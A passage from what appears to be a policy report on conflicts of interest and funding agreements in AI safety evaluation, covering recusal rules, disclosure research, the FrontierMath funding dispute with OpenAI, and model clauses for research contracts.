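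The rule binds only researchers with Public Health Service money. But MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) notes that certain foundations have chosen to apply the rule, and an AI safety funder could do the same instead of drafting its own. The funder would also have to train people. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires anyone who breaks the rules to repeat the training within 30 days.

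A list of current interests will miss recent and prospective ones. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are evaluators. The standard's question about employment covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

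Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR. METR's May 2026 report on the risks at several developers, including OpenAI, credits this person under "Evaluations and infrastructure", but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the person's previous job at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman's complaint is that the checklist didn't require METR to disclose it.

### Weighing an interest

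The size of a conflict of interest is what the person would lose by giving an honest answer. Suppose an evaluator owns $200,000 of a company's shares, and publishing a damning report would lower the share price by 5%, costing her $10,000. Her colleague owns no shares but is talking to the same company about a job that pays $300,000 a year more than his current one. If the report had a 30% chance of ending those talks, publishing it would cost him $90,000 in the first year, on average. A policy that banned owning shares but ignored job talks would exclude the evaluator with less to lose.

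There is evidence from finance that job prospects bias people. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before leaving, these analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did, but not the other companies they covered. However, deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found signs that lawyers at the US financial regulator enforced the rules more aggressively when they had private careers in view, perhaps to show their skills to the law firms they hoped to join, which might value toughness. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer under review is in the same position as the analysts.

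Closeness depends on the person's part in the decision. An engineer who keeps the test servers running has little influence over a report's conclusions, while the lead author and their boss have a lot.

An assessor's ties to a rival of the company it assesses are also a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still has it, but would not forbid the arrangement. He cites no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A tie like this would more likely make an assessment too harsh than too lenient. By comparison, American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines may discuss a drug but not vote on it if they have ties to the maker of a competing product.

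Someone other than the person with the conflict should assess it. A team of four without a legal department could ask a board member to do this, or trade reviews with another small organisation.

### Removing, recusing, supervising

Selling the shares or ending the job talks removes the conflict, but sometimes that isn't possible. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for an evaluator this winter may still have locked-up shares, and the evaluator would have to keep that person off Anthropic work until the lock-up ends.

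Recusal is the next best remedy. A recused person should not see drafts or choose their own replacement. Public funders use recusal routinely. Britain's Medical Research Council, according to its *Conflicts of interest*, doesn't assign an application to a panellist once it has identified a conflict.

*Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020) proposes a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. Fund members would recuse themselves when an applicant was a close relative or a romantic partner, or had been a romantic partner within the past year. Members who lived with an applicant, or were close friends with one, could still vote if the fund published the tie. The draft defines close friendship as spending roughly four hours a month together, alone or in small groups, or sharing a substantial project.

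Habryka defended this by arguing that recusal loses expertise. The members worked part-time, and usually only one or two of them knew enough about a project to judge it. Those members were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they stepped aside, the grant was much less likely to be made, so applicants and grantmakers would both be worse off for getting to know each other. Jonas Vollmer replied that a recused member could still share what they knew with the others, who would then have to look harder at the application. Habryka answered that busy part-timers never manage to pass on that much knowledge.

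How a fund replaces a conflicted member's expertise should probably depend on the size of the grant. A second reviewer who spends 20 hours on an application at $150 an hour costs $3,000, which is 15% of a $20,000 grant but 0.15% of a $2 million one. The fund can afford to pay for that reviewer on large grants, while on small ones it can let the conflicted member write up the case and have someone else decide.

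Supervision suits cases where an organisation can't do without the conflicted person, but it doesn't help much if the supervisor works for that person. To be able to disagree, the supervisor needs to see the raw results as well as the finished report. The federal health rule lists an independent monitor among its possible remedies, and Open Philanthropy's summary mentions an independent reviewer.

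Recusal also protects privacy better than disclosure. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft kept most recusals private, so a member could avoid judging a former partner without making the relationship public. But outsiders then can't tell whether anyone recuses themselves. An organisation could fix this by publishing the number of recusals each year, without names.

Open Philanthropy's summary provides for disclosing conflicts to colleagues but not to the public. In the same discussion, a commenter called Larks said this made them trust its grants significantly less. Larks accepted that an organization advising a few rich people who can see its files has less need to publish conflicts than a fund that collects money from strangers. That justification is weaker now that Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, invites other donors into its funds.

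### Three cases under the written policies

The strictest rules in the comparison below apply to US financial auditors, who check listed companies' accounts on behalf of investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) limits who can own shares in a client. Its limits cover the audit team, everyone above the team in the firm, partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependants of all these people. If any of them owns a single share in the client, the whole firm no longer counts as independent, and the client may need a new audit. This gives the firm a strong reason to enforce the limits among its staff.

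The two evaluators' policies are much shorter. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain. Apollo Research, unlike METR, generally asks clients to pay a market price. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation and refuses work whose fee depends on the result.

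| Policy | Assessor holds shares in the assessed company | Grantmaker's spouse runs a grantee | Researcher is negotiating a job with the company under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | List the holding; legal team sets the remedy | List the tie; recusal possible but not automatic | No specific clause; report the conflict once it is foreseeable |
| Long-Term Future Fund, with its parent policy | Recusal if the interest is "substantial" | Recusal | Recusal once the person "reasonably expects" the job |
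| METR | Mitigate, or disclose in the report | Not a grantmaker | Mitigate, or disclose in the report |
| Apollo Research | Recusal | Not a grantmaker | Recusal only if a possible job counts as a financial interest |
| US auditor rules | Sell, or stay off the audit | If the spouse runs the client, stay off the audit | Leave the audit until the talks end |
| US health research rule | Report above $5,000, or any amount if unlisted; institution sets the remedy | Covers researchers, not funders | Nothing to report before payment starts |

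The health rule would require less of an assessor who owns Anthropic shares now that the company is listed. Before the listing, an assessor following the rule would have had to report even a single share. At the listing price of $83, they could hold 60 without reporting them. That may be reasonable for a laboratory scientist, but someone evaluating a company has little need to own any of its shares. Open Philanthropy's summary has a different gap. It bans staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but doesn't clearly require them to sell shares they already own.

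Open Philanthropy gives a grantmaker's spouse as an example of a conflict, but its summary leaves the remedy to the legal team. Automatic recusal would be safer, because no expertise could make up for the conflict in a grant to one's own household. The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy required only disclosure if a member's partner worked for an applicant, whereas the parent policy, also a draft, treated a partner's employer as the member's own organisation and required recusal. The stricter clause should apply, because the Fund's draft was meant to add to the parent policy.

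The third case has already come up. METR assessed Anthropic before the listing, in a report published in November 2026. Bak-Coleman found in the report's disclosures that one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate. METR told readers about the talks, as its policy promises for a conflict it has not removed. Bak-Coleman doesn't say how large a part the evaluator played or whether anyone checked their work.

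An accounting firm would have had to do more. Under the profession's rules, an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client must tell the firm and leave the audit until the talks end, and the firm considers whether to recheck the auditor's work. After the collapse of Enron, whose accounting staff included people who had worked for its auditor, Congress added a waiting period: if a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client within a year of working on the audit, the firm may no longer count as independent. Evaluators could adopt the rule on job talks immediately. A waiting period is harder to adopt, because researchers might not become evaluators if they then couldn't work for any developer for a year.

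### A small field

Conflicts of interest are harder to find and handle in AI safety because so many people in the field know one another. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Infobae reports that its staff also include former Anthropic employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have had space in Anthropic's offices since October, and people who share an office for months tend to become friends, even if their employer chose them carefully.

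Gyges quotes METR's disclosure and credits METR for its candour, but argues that it would probably have to recuse itself if held to an accountant's standard. He writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict.

The comparison is fair, and American practice mostly supports it. The SEC's rules list spouses and other close relatives but not friends or housemates. However, a friendship alone can be enough to fail the rules' general test, which is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor impartial. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two partners. One had become too friendly with a client's finance chief, and the other had a romance with a client's chief accountant.

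But METR's disclosure doesn't say that anyone assessing Anthropic had lived with or dated its staff. The rules on relatives also apply to the people on an audit and those above them, so a firm can often solve the problem by choosing a different team. Anthropic's ban on reviewers who are related to its staff or live with them works similarly, but it doesn't cover friends or former partners.

Accountants are also laxer than METR in one respect, because the companies they audit pay them. An evaluator that met both standards would be more independent than accountants or METR, although METR might still have indirect exposure through its funders' shares.

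METR's defenders can reply that expertise is scarce. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The best-qualified people have often worked for a developer, and a rule against friends in the industry would exclude them.

The burden of a strict rule would depend on how many people it excluded from each assessment. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If the rule barred ten of them from assessing Anthropic, the other fifteen could still supply a team of six. Someone whose partner works for OpenAI might be free to assess Anthropic, as long as METR managed the tie to a rival. METR's leaders are harder to replace because they oversee every assessment. When they have conflicts, METR could ask an outsider without close ties to approve the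 conclusions. A shortage of experts is a good reason to let those with conflicts explain things to the team, but a much weaker reason to let them write its conclusions.

METR's published work shows that its ties don't rule out criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk. Gyges could fairly answer that questioning a survey is easier than publishing a finding that might stop a launch.

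The policies differ most on friendship. Open Philanthropy's investigators list close friends, and the Long-Term Future Fund's draft would have published some friendships. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, but discloses no friendships to readers. Publishing every friendship in a small field would overwhelm readers and intrude on people's lives. It makes more sense to record close friendships internally and keep people with those ties out of the final judgement.

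### When a co-founder marries into the industry

The most discussed family tie in the field is Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient, and Amodei is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. Karnofsky has said that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

The tie already mattered in 2017, before Anthropic existed, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The public page about the grant disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and another OpenAI researcher, both of whom were advising Open Philanthropy. That was far more than most foundations would have disclosed. The Long-Term Future Fund's later draft would have required disclosure for a shared house and recusal for a close family relationship with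 an applicant.

Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, so his marriage bears on a Coefficient grant only if he still influences it or if the people deciding are close to him. Some of them may be his former colleagues, and the summary tells investigators to list mentors and close friends. The legal team should know if someone close to him is considering a grant to one of Anthropic's critics. The marriage doesn't show that anyone at Coefficient has favoured Anthropic. Coefficient could make it easier to believe that no one has by stating who recuses themselves from grants that concern the company.

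### What disclosure does to advice

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore used a game to test disclosure. One group of students, the estimators, briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In one version, the estimators knew about the second group's conflict of interest.

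| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, conflict hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. The estimators trusted the advisers less and guessed $6.02 below the suggestion instead of $3.35, but this extra discount of $2.67 did not offset the increase, so their guesses rose by $1.33. The estimators earned less than when the conflict was hidden, and the advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect, and that a warning may make exaggeration feel fair.

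The game lacked several things that restrain a real evaluator. The advisers had no reputation to protect, nobody rechecked their suggestions, and they couldn't turn down the conflict. Later experiments added some of these. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure worked better when people could punish biased advisers. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. That is probably the best argument for compulsory disclosure. An evaluator who knows that her report will mention any discussions about a job may put them off until she has finished it.

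Even expert readers don't reliably adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial on about 1,500 papers submitted to a medical journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures rated the papers about the same as reviewers who did not. Doctors reacted more strongly in the trial described in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012). They were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the study, but they marked down rigorous studies as well as weak ones.

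A disclosure is more useful when it includes the size of the conflict and what the organisation did about it. If readers learn only that "one author has a financial interest in the company", they have to guess how much to discount the findings. They can judge this better if they know that the author owns between $10,000 and $50,000 of its shares, ran two of the nine tests, and had no part in the conclusions. Readers also need the disclosure before they rely on the work, which is why the late news that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath caused such trouble.

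### The philosophers' letter

In 2026 a group of philosophers published an open letter asking their journals to require authors to disclose ties to the AI industry. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about the letter, reports that the letter had over 150 signatories within the week. The proposed disclosures would include "close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies" and would extend to papers already in print.

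The essay argues that philosophy needs such rules too. A reader can check an argument without knowing who paid for it, but the author still chooses which questions to raise and which objections to take seriously, and readers can't see what was left out. A company could also fund only philosophers who already hold convenient views, which would produce a selection effect like the one in heart research.

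The essay supports disclosure of funding but objects to much of the rest. It argues that the clause on personal relationships is too broad, that retroactive disclosure is unfair to authors who broke no rule when they submitted their work, and that a failure to disclose may deserve a correction rather than a retraction. The objection about personal relationships is the strongest. A philosopher with a friend at Google has a far weaker interest than one with a grant from it, and journals have no staff to decide which friendships are close. They could limit the duty to spouses, partners and dependants, as the health rule does for money.

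Retroactive disclosure is easier to defend if it is voluntary and carries no penalty. Readers still use old papers, and an author can add a line about funding without admitting misconduct.

Another objection is that industry money is the wrong target. According to the essay, most philosophical work on AI is critical of it, and philosophers have their own reasons to be hostile, since chatbots have made their teaching harder and journals prefer papers that find problems. Foundations steer research too. The essay's main example is the Mellon Foundation, a dominant funder of the humanities that decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. But by the essay's own account, the letter says disclosure should be standard for all externally funded research. The essay's author, who has taken no AI industry money, follows the same principle by naming the two organisations that supported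 the essay, including the John Templeton Foundation.

The last concern raised in the essay is that disclosure will turn into a blacklist. If some signatories think AI companies are as harmful as tobacco companies, they may want more than a footnote, and colleagues could use the disclosures to shun people. The letter doesn't propose this, though it does invite journals to "do more than require disclosure". A journal could reduce the risk by showing disclosures to readers but not to the reviewers who decide whether to accept a paper. Withholding them from reviewers would lose little, since the medical reviewers took so little notice of them.

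Disclosures in journals may be most useful to people who study the field as a whole. Bak-Coleman and his colleagues had to reconstruct social media researchers' industry ties from public records, which omitted many of those ties. With complete disclosures, someone could count how often industry-funded philosophers reach conclusions that suit their funders, and compare that rate with the rate among philosophers funded by Mellon or by no one.

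### Checking a policy from outside

Outsiders rarely see conflicts of interest, but they can look for evidence that an organisation has a working procedure for handling them. The full text of the rules is more convincing than a summary, which usually leaves out the exceptions and definitions. In a field this small, an evaluator with forty staff that reports no recusals in three years is probably not looking for conflicts.

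Anyone can check for undisclosed conflicts without relying on the organisation's honesty, by comparing the author lists of past evaluations with the authors' current employers. If someone joined a developer three months after assessing it, they were quite possibly discussing a job with it while they wrote, and the report should have disclosed those discussions. One such move may be a coincidence. If it happens repeatedly and the reports never mention job talks, the organisation either isn't asking its staff about them or isn't telling its readers.

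## Writing the funding agreement

A researcher can tell readers who paid for a study only if the contract allows it. In 2024 Epoch AI agreed to ask OpenAI's permission before naming it as a funder, and many of the mathematicians who worked on the project didn't know that an AI company was funding it. Epoch later apologised. A clause allowing Epoch to name OpenAI from the start would have prevented most of the trouble.

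### The FrontierMath contract

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, which Epoch built with more than 60 mathematicians. The problems have to stay secret because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without solving the problems. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI.

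According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and it needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

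Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024. It didn't get an answer in time, so the first version of its paper left OpenAI out. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and said it had solved 25.2% of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch now had permission and updated the paper to thank OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". Readers still didn't learn that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

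In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch hadn't told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement. The contractor claimed that most had expected only Epoch to use their work. Their non-disclosure agreements covered the problems but not the funding. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six significant contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Hong's account is second-hand, but Epoch has confirmed that many contributors didn't know about the arrangement.

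Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. That excuse is weaker in light of Epoch's own statement, which shows that the contract only barred it from naming the company. Epoch could always have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It conceded that it should have done so more systematically, and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part.

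Besiroglu also said that OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI progress, who demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained "directly or indirectly" on material it had access to, but offered no evidence that it had. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o3.

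Epoch's safeguard was meant to be a hold-out set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would never see. If a model did much worse on those than on the rest, that would suggest it had seen the other solutions. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until the set was ready. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore confirm the 25.2% when OpenAI announced it.

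Epoch planned to put 50 problems in the set. OpenAI would own them and receive the questions, but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer thought withholding the solutions was not enough. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he called Epoch's messages about the set "muddled" and wanted a test on problems that no one at OpenAI had seen. He had a point, because a company that has the questions in advance can pay mathematicians to solve them. But Epoch normally has to send questions to OpenAI's servers to test its models, so even a secret question may not stay secret after the first test.

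### Weak and strong clauses

The FrontierMath agreement let Epoch publish whatever results it liked, which was more freedom than many people assumed it had. The agreement's other terms show why freedom to publish isn't enough. The table gives a weak and a strong version of the most important terms. The wording is illustrative, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

| Term | Weak wording | Strong wording |
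|---|---|---|
| Scope | The researcher will do such work as the funder may reasonably direct. | The researcher will study the question in the annex and choose the methods. Only a document that both sides sign can change the question. |
| Ownership | The funder owns all data, materials and results. | The researcher owns them. The funder may use them for the purposes in the annex, on terms that any other developer can also have. |
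| Naming the funder | Neither side will disclose this agreement without the other's consent. | From the day of signing, the researcher may tell anyone who is paying, how much, and what the funder receives in return. |
| Publication | The researcher may publish with the funder's approval, which the funder will not unreasonably withhold. | The researcher alone decides whether, when and in what words to publish. The funder may ask for cuts only under the review clause. |
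| Review | The funder may review drafts and remove confidential information. | The funder has 30 days to point out personal data, details of unreleased products, or instructions for an attack. After that, the researcher may publish. |
| Criticism | Neither side will damage the other's reputation. | Nothing in this agreement stops the researcher or its staff from criticising the funder, now or later. |
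| Termination | Either side may leave on 30 days' notice. | The funder may stop paying only if the researcher misuses the money, breaks the law or fails to do the work. |
| Contributors | The researcher is responsible for its own contractors. | Before anyone agrees to contribute, the researcher will tell them who is paying, who will own their work and who will see it. |

#### Disclosure and contributors

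The strong clause on naming the funder would have let Epoch name OpenAI in the November paper. The clause also covers what the funder receives, because the name alone wouldn't have helped people judge o3's score. They needed to know that OpenAI could see the solutions, which they didn't learn until a month after the launch.

Giving a researcher the right to disclose a funder doesn't ensure that contributors are told. Epoch was free to tell its mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it often didn't. The mathematicians needed a clause requiring Epoch to tell them before recruiting them. Since contributors don't sign the funder's agreement and may not be able to enforce it, the researcher should repeat the promise in each contributor's contract. Some people will then turn the work down, so the project may take longer or cost more. But without notice, some of Epoch's mathematicians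 might have written problems for a company they would have refused to help.

#### Ownership and use

OpenAI owned the problems, so it could test a model on them whenever it liked, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test theirs. Under the strong clause, Epoch could have offered every developer the same access or refused it to all.

OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems should have been in writing and should have covered more than training. Suppose a funder has 20 versions of an unfinished model, each of which would solve 25% of 300 problems on average, with results that vary independently. If the funder tests them all and keeps the best performer, that version will score about 30% by luck, even if the funder never trained on the problems. The annex should therefore limit the funder to testing finished models and rule out using the scores to choose between versions.

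Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has kept such a promise, because they can't watch it train a model. A written promise is still worth having, because an employee who sees a breach can point to the text and the researcher can sue. The agreement could also bar the funder from announcing a score until the researcher has confirmed it on held-out problems. With that clause, OpenAI would have had to wait for Epoch's hold-out set or launch o3 without announcing its 25.2% score.

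For other kinds of research, a team needs to own its data to be able to defend its findings later. X's demand that some researchers delete their data would have been much weaker if the researchers had owned their copies.

#### Publication and review

If the funder promises not to "unreasonably" withhold approval and the two sides later disagree, a court may have to decide what is reasonable. By then, the developer may have replaced the model in the report.

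A right to review drafts can become a veto if it has no deadline. If the deadline restarts with every draft, a funder that gets 30 days for the first draft and 30 more for each of three revisions can delay a report for four months. The agreement should give the funder one review period, with a few extra days only for new passages. If the two sides disagree about whether a passage contains a secret listed in the agreement, a neutral expert can decide while the researcher publishes the rest. The report should say where the funder had something removed.

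#### Scope, criticism and termination

A funder that can redirect a study can stop it from reaching an awkward result without suppressing anything. For example, a team might be halfway through testing how well a developer monitors its AI agents when the developer asks the team to study misuse by customers instead. The requirement for both signatures still allows a change when there is a good reason for it, as there sometimes is, such as the withdrawal of the model under study.

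Defamation law already gives companies a remedy against damaging falsehoods, so a ban on harming a funder's reputation mainly restricts true statements and fair opinions. The strong clause also names the researcher's staff, because a funder could otherwise leave the organisation free to speak while asking its employees to sign separate non-disparagement promises.

The power to withdraw funding can be as effective as a veto over findings. Suppose a team of four costs $800,000 a year and a funder has promised to support it for two years. If the funder can leave on 30 days' notice, the team can never count on more than about $67,000. The team would know this when deciding how to word a finding about the funder. Drug companies cancelled their contracts with the heart researcher Winkle, who could have enforced a clause limiting the grounds for termination if the contracts had included one.

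Funders can fairly object to paying for bad work. The termination clause lets them stop paying if the researcher doesn't do the work, but the agreement should define this as failing to carry out the agreed plan, not as producing results the funder doesn't find useful. A funder that loses interest can decline to renew.

### FrontierMath after the dispute

Epoch's apology for the contract didn't undo it, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but Epoch now says precisely which part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the numbers for Tiers 1–3 (the base set) and Tier 4 (a smaller set of harder problems), along with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

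| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI can see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI can see | 237 | 28 |
| Model's score on problems whose solutions OpenAI has | 52% | 25% |
| Model's score on held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

The model did worse on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 but better on those in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. These results give no sign that OpenAI cheated, but the test isn't very sensitive. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, an advantage of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be mistaken for chance. Tier 4 partly answers Romer's objection, because OpenAI doesn't receive 20 of its questions.

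In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Any secret benchmark is hard for outsiders to check, and OpenAI's control over who could see the problems probably made this one harder. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states near the top that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

Epoch changed the terms more thoroughly for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. It consists of questions that no human had solved when Epoch chose them, so there are no solutions to leak. A program called a verifier checks each proposed answer. The pilot announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, names Schmidt Sciences as the funder in its first line. Epoch sells access to the verifiers and has committed to offer it uniformly and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must notify Epoch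 and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. Contributors may still work on their own problems.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns Open Problems and that OpenAI was the only buyer of verifier access when the full version launched in July 2026. Other developers could buy access on the same terms, but they may have found the price too high or the benchmark uninteresting. OpenAI can therefore still run tests in-house that they can't, though no contract now prevents them from buying access. Epoch's published descriptions of the terms don't mention any limit on using the verifiers to train models, so that question, left open in 2024, may still be unresolved.

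In September 2026 Epoch AI went further and released a fully public benchmark. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, along with all the code for running the test, so no funder can have privileged access. The announcement doesn't say who paid for the benchmark or for the more than $220,000 of computing that Epoch reports using on a pre-release OpenAI model. Epoch has promised to disclose industry sponsorship, so the omission should mean that there was none, but one sentence would have settled the question. A disclosure clause should cover computing credits as well as cash.

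### What a developer can fairly keep secret

Developers have good reasons for some confidentiality. A researcher who finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack shouldn't publish the method before the developer has had time to fix the flaw. Software security researchers commonly give companies 90 days, and a similar limit would suit most flaws in AI models. Some details, such as steps towards a biological weapon, would stay dangerous after any fix, and the researcher should never publish them. But the developer's customers still need to know that the weakness existed and how serious it was.

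A developer that shares an unreleased model can also fairly ask to keep the model's features and launch date from competitors. That justifies delaying a report until the launch or a fixed date, whichever comes first. Without the fixed date, a developer could suppress a finding by postponing the launch indefinitely. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an unpublished evaluation might also move their price. The agreement can forbid researchers from trading on the evaluation and set the hour of publication without requiring the company to approve the findings.

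Privacy justifies permanent cuts, but only narrow ones. If a study uses customers' conversations with a model, the researcher can remove names and quotations and still report how often the model gave dangerous advice. Someone independent should check any claim that privacy requires a cut. When Meta appealed to minors' privacy, outsiders couldn't tell whether the appeal was justified.

None of these reasons justified hiding who paid for FrontierMath. OpenAI might reasonably have preferred that rivals not know it was investing in a mathematics test. But Epoch could have kept OpenAI's name secret and still told readers that an AI company owned the problems and could see the solutions, which would have warned them to treat that company's scores with care. The weak disclosure clause prevents even this compromise because it covers the whole agreement.

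A researcher who insists on every strong clause may lose the work. Developers can do more testing in-house or hire someone less demanding, and Epoch had approached several funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. But Besiroglu later said that Epoch should have pushed harder for transparency. He was probably right, since OpenAI would have given up little by agreeing. A team with little bargaining power could accept a longer review period or less information about the product, but it should insist on the right to name the funder and publish without approval. Embedded evaluators need more detailed rules on redaction because they see so many of a developer's secrets.

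When a client wants a private product, a contract can separate it from the public research. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* describes how Epoch wrote brief private reports for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, then published the data it had collected. Epoch AI's *Our funding* says the organization prefers public work but occasionally makes exceptions, such as advising governments on sensitive subjects. Such arrangements are easier to defend if the public list of clients includes them, because readers then know that some findings stayed private.

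### University and foundation terms

Researchers can borrow most of the strong clauses from universities, which have negotiated the same points with companies for decades. American universities usually refuse to give a sponsor a veto over publication. They typically let the sponsor review a manuscript for 30 to 60 days so that it can remove its own confidential information and protect inventions it might patent. They refuse a veto partly on principle and partly because US export controls exempt research meant for open publication, and a veto can put that exemption at risk.

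Universities also usually own what their staff produce and give the sponsor a licence or the first chance to negotiate one. Their contracts often stop either side from using the other's name in advertising but let the university disclose who the sponsor is and how much it paid. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI was much more restrictive. A small AI safety group could copy the university terms on publication and disclosure almost word for word, and a developer that already funds university laboratories has probably accepted them.

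University contracts are weaker on termination. Many let the sponsor end the contract on 30 to 90 days' notice as long as it pays for commitments that the university can't cancel. A group of four people needs a stricter clause because it can't absorb the loss of funding and keep its researchers employed, as a university often can.

Foundations usually ask for less control. They commonly require the recipient to spend the money on the agreed purpose, report on it and return anything left over. US tax law requires terms like these when a private foundation makes a grant to an organisation that isn't a public charity. But even an unrestricted grant can come with a confidentiality clause or a ban on criticism. If a foundation publishes its standard agreement, applicants and critics can check it for such clauses. The foundation can also list any exceptions beside each grant.

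Outsiders seldom see a signed contract, but they can look for evidence of its terms. Online archives often keep every version of a paper, so anyone can check whether it named a funder from the start or only after a product launch. Outsiders can also ask a research organisation whether it has any funder it is not allowed to name, and whether any funder can delay or stop a publication. An organisation with no such restrictions can answer "no" to both questions. If a contract forbids an organisation to answer, it can say so.

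## Access, computing credits and office space as support

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still depend on them. METR gets tokens and model access from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. For its deeper assessments, it also needs internal documents, answers from engineers, and sometimes a desk in the developer's office. Unless a contract prevents it, the developer can withdraw any of this at will.

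### What a developer can withdraw

Much of METR's work needs a developer's cooperation. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, of which METR labels 12 "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download and run. METR also tests some models after release without the developer's help, but by then the public is already using them.

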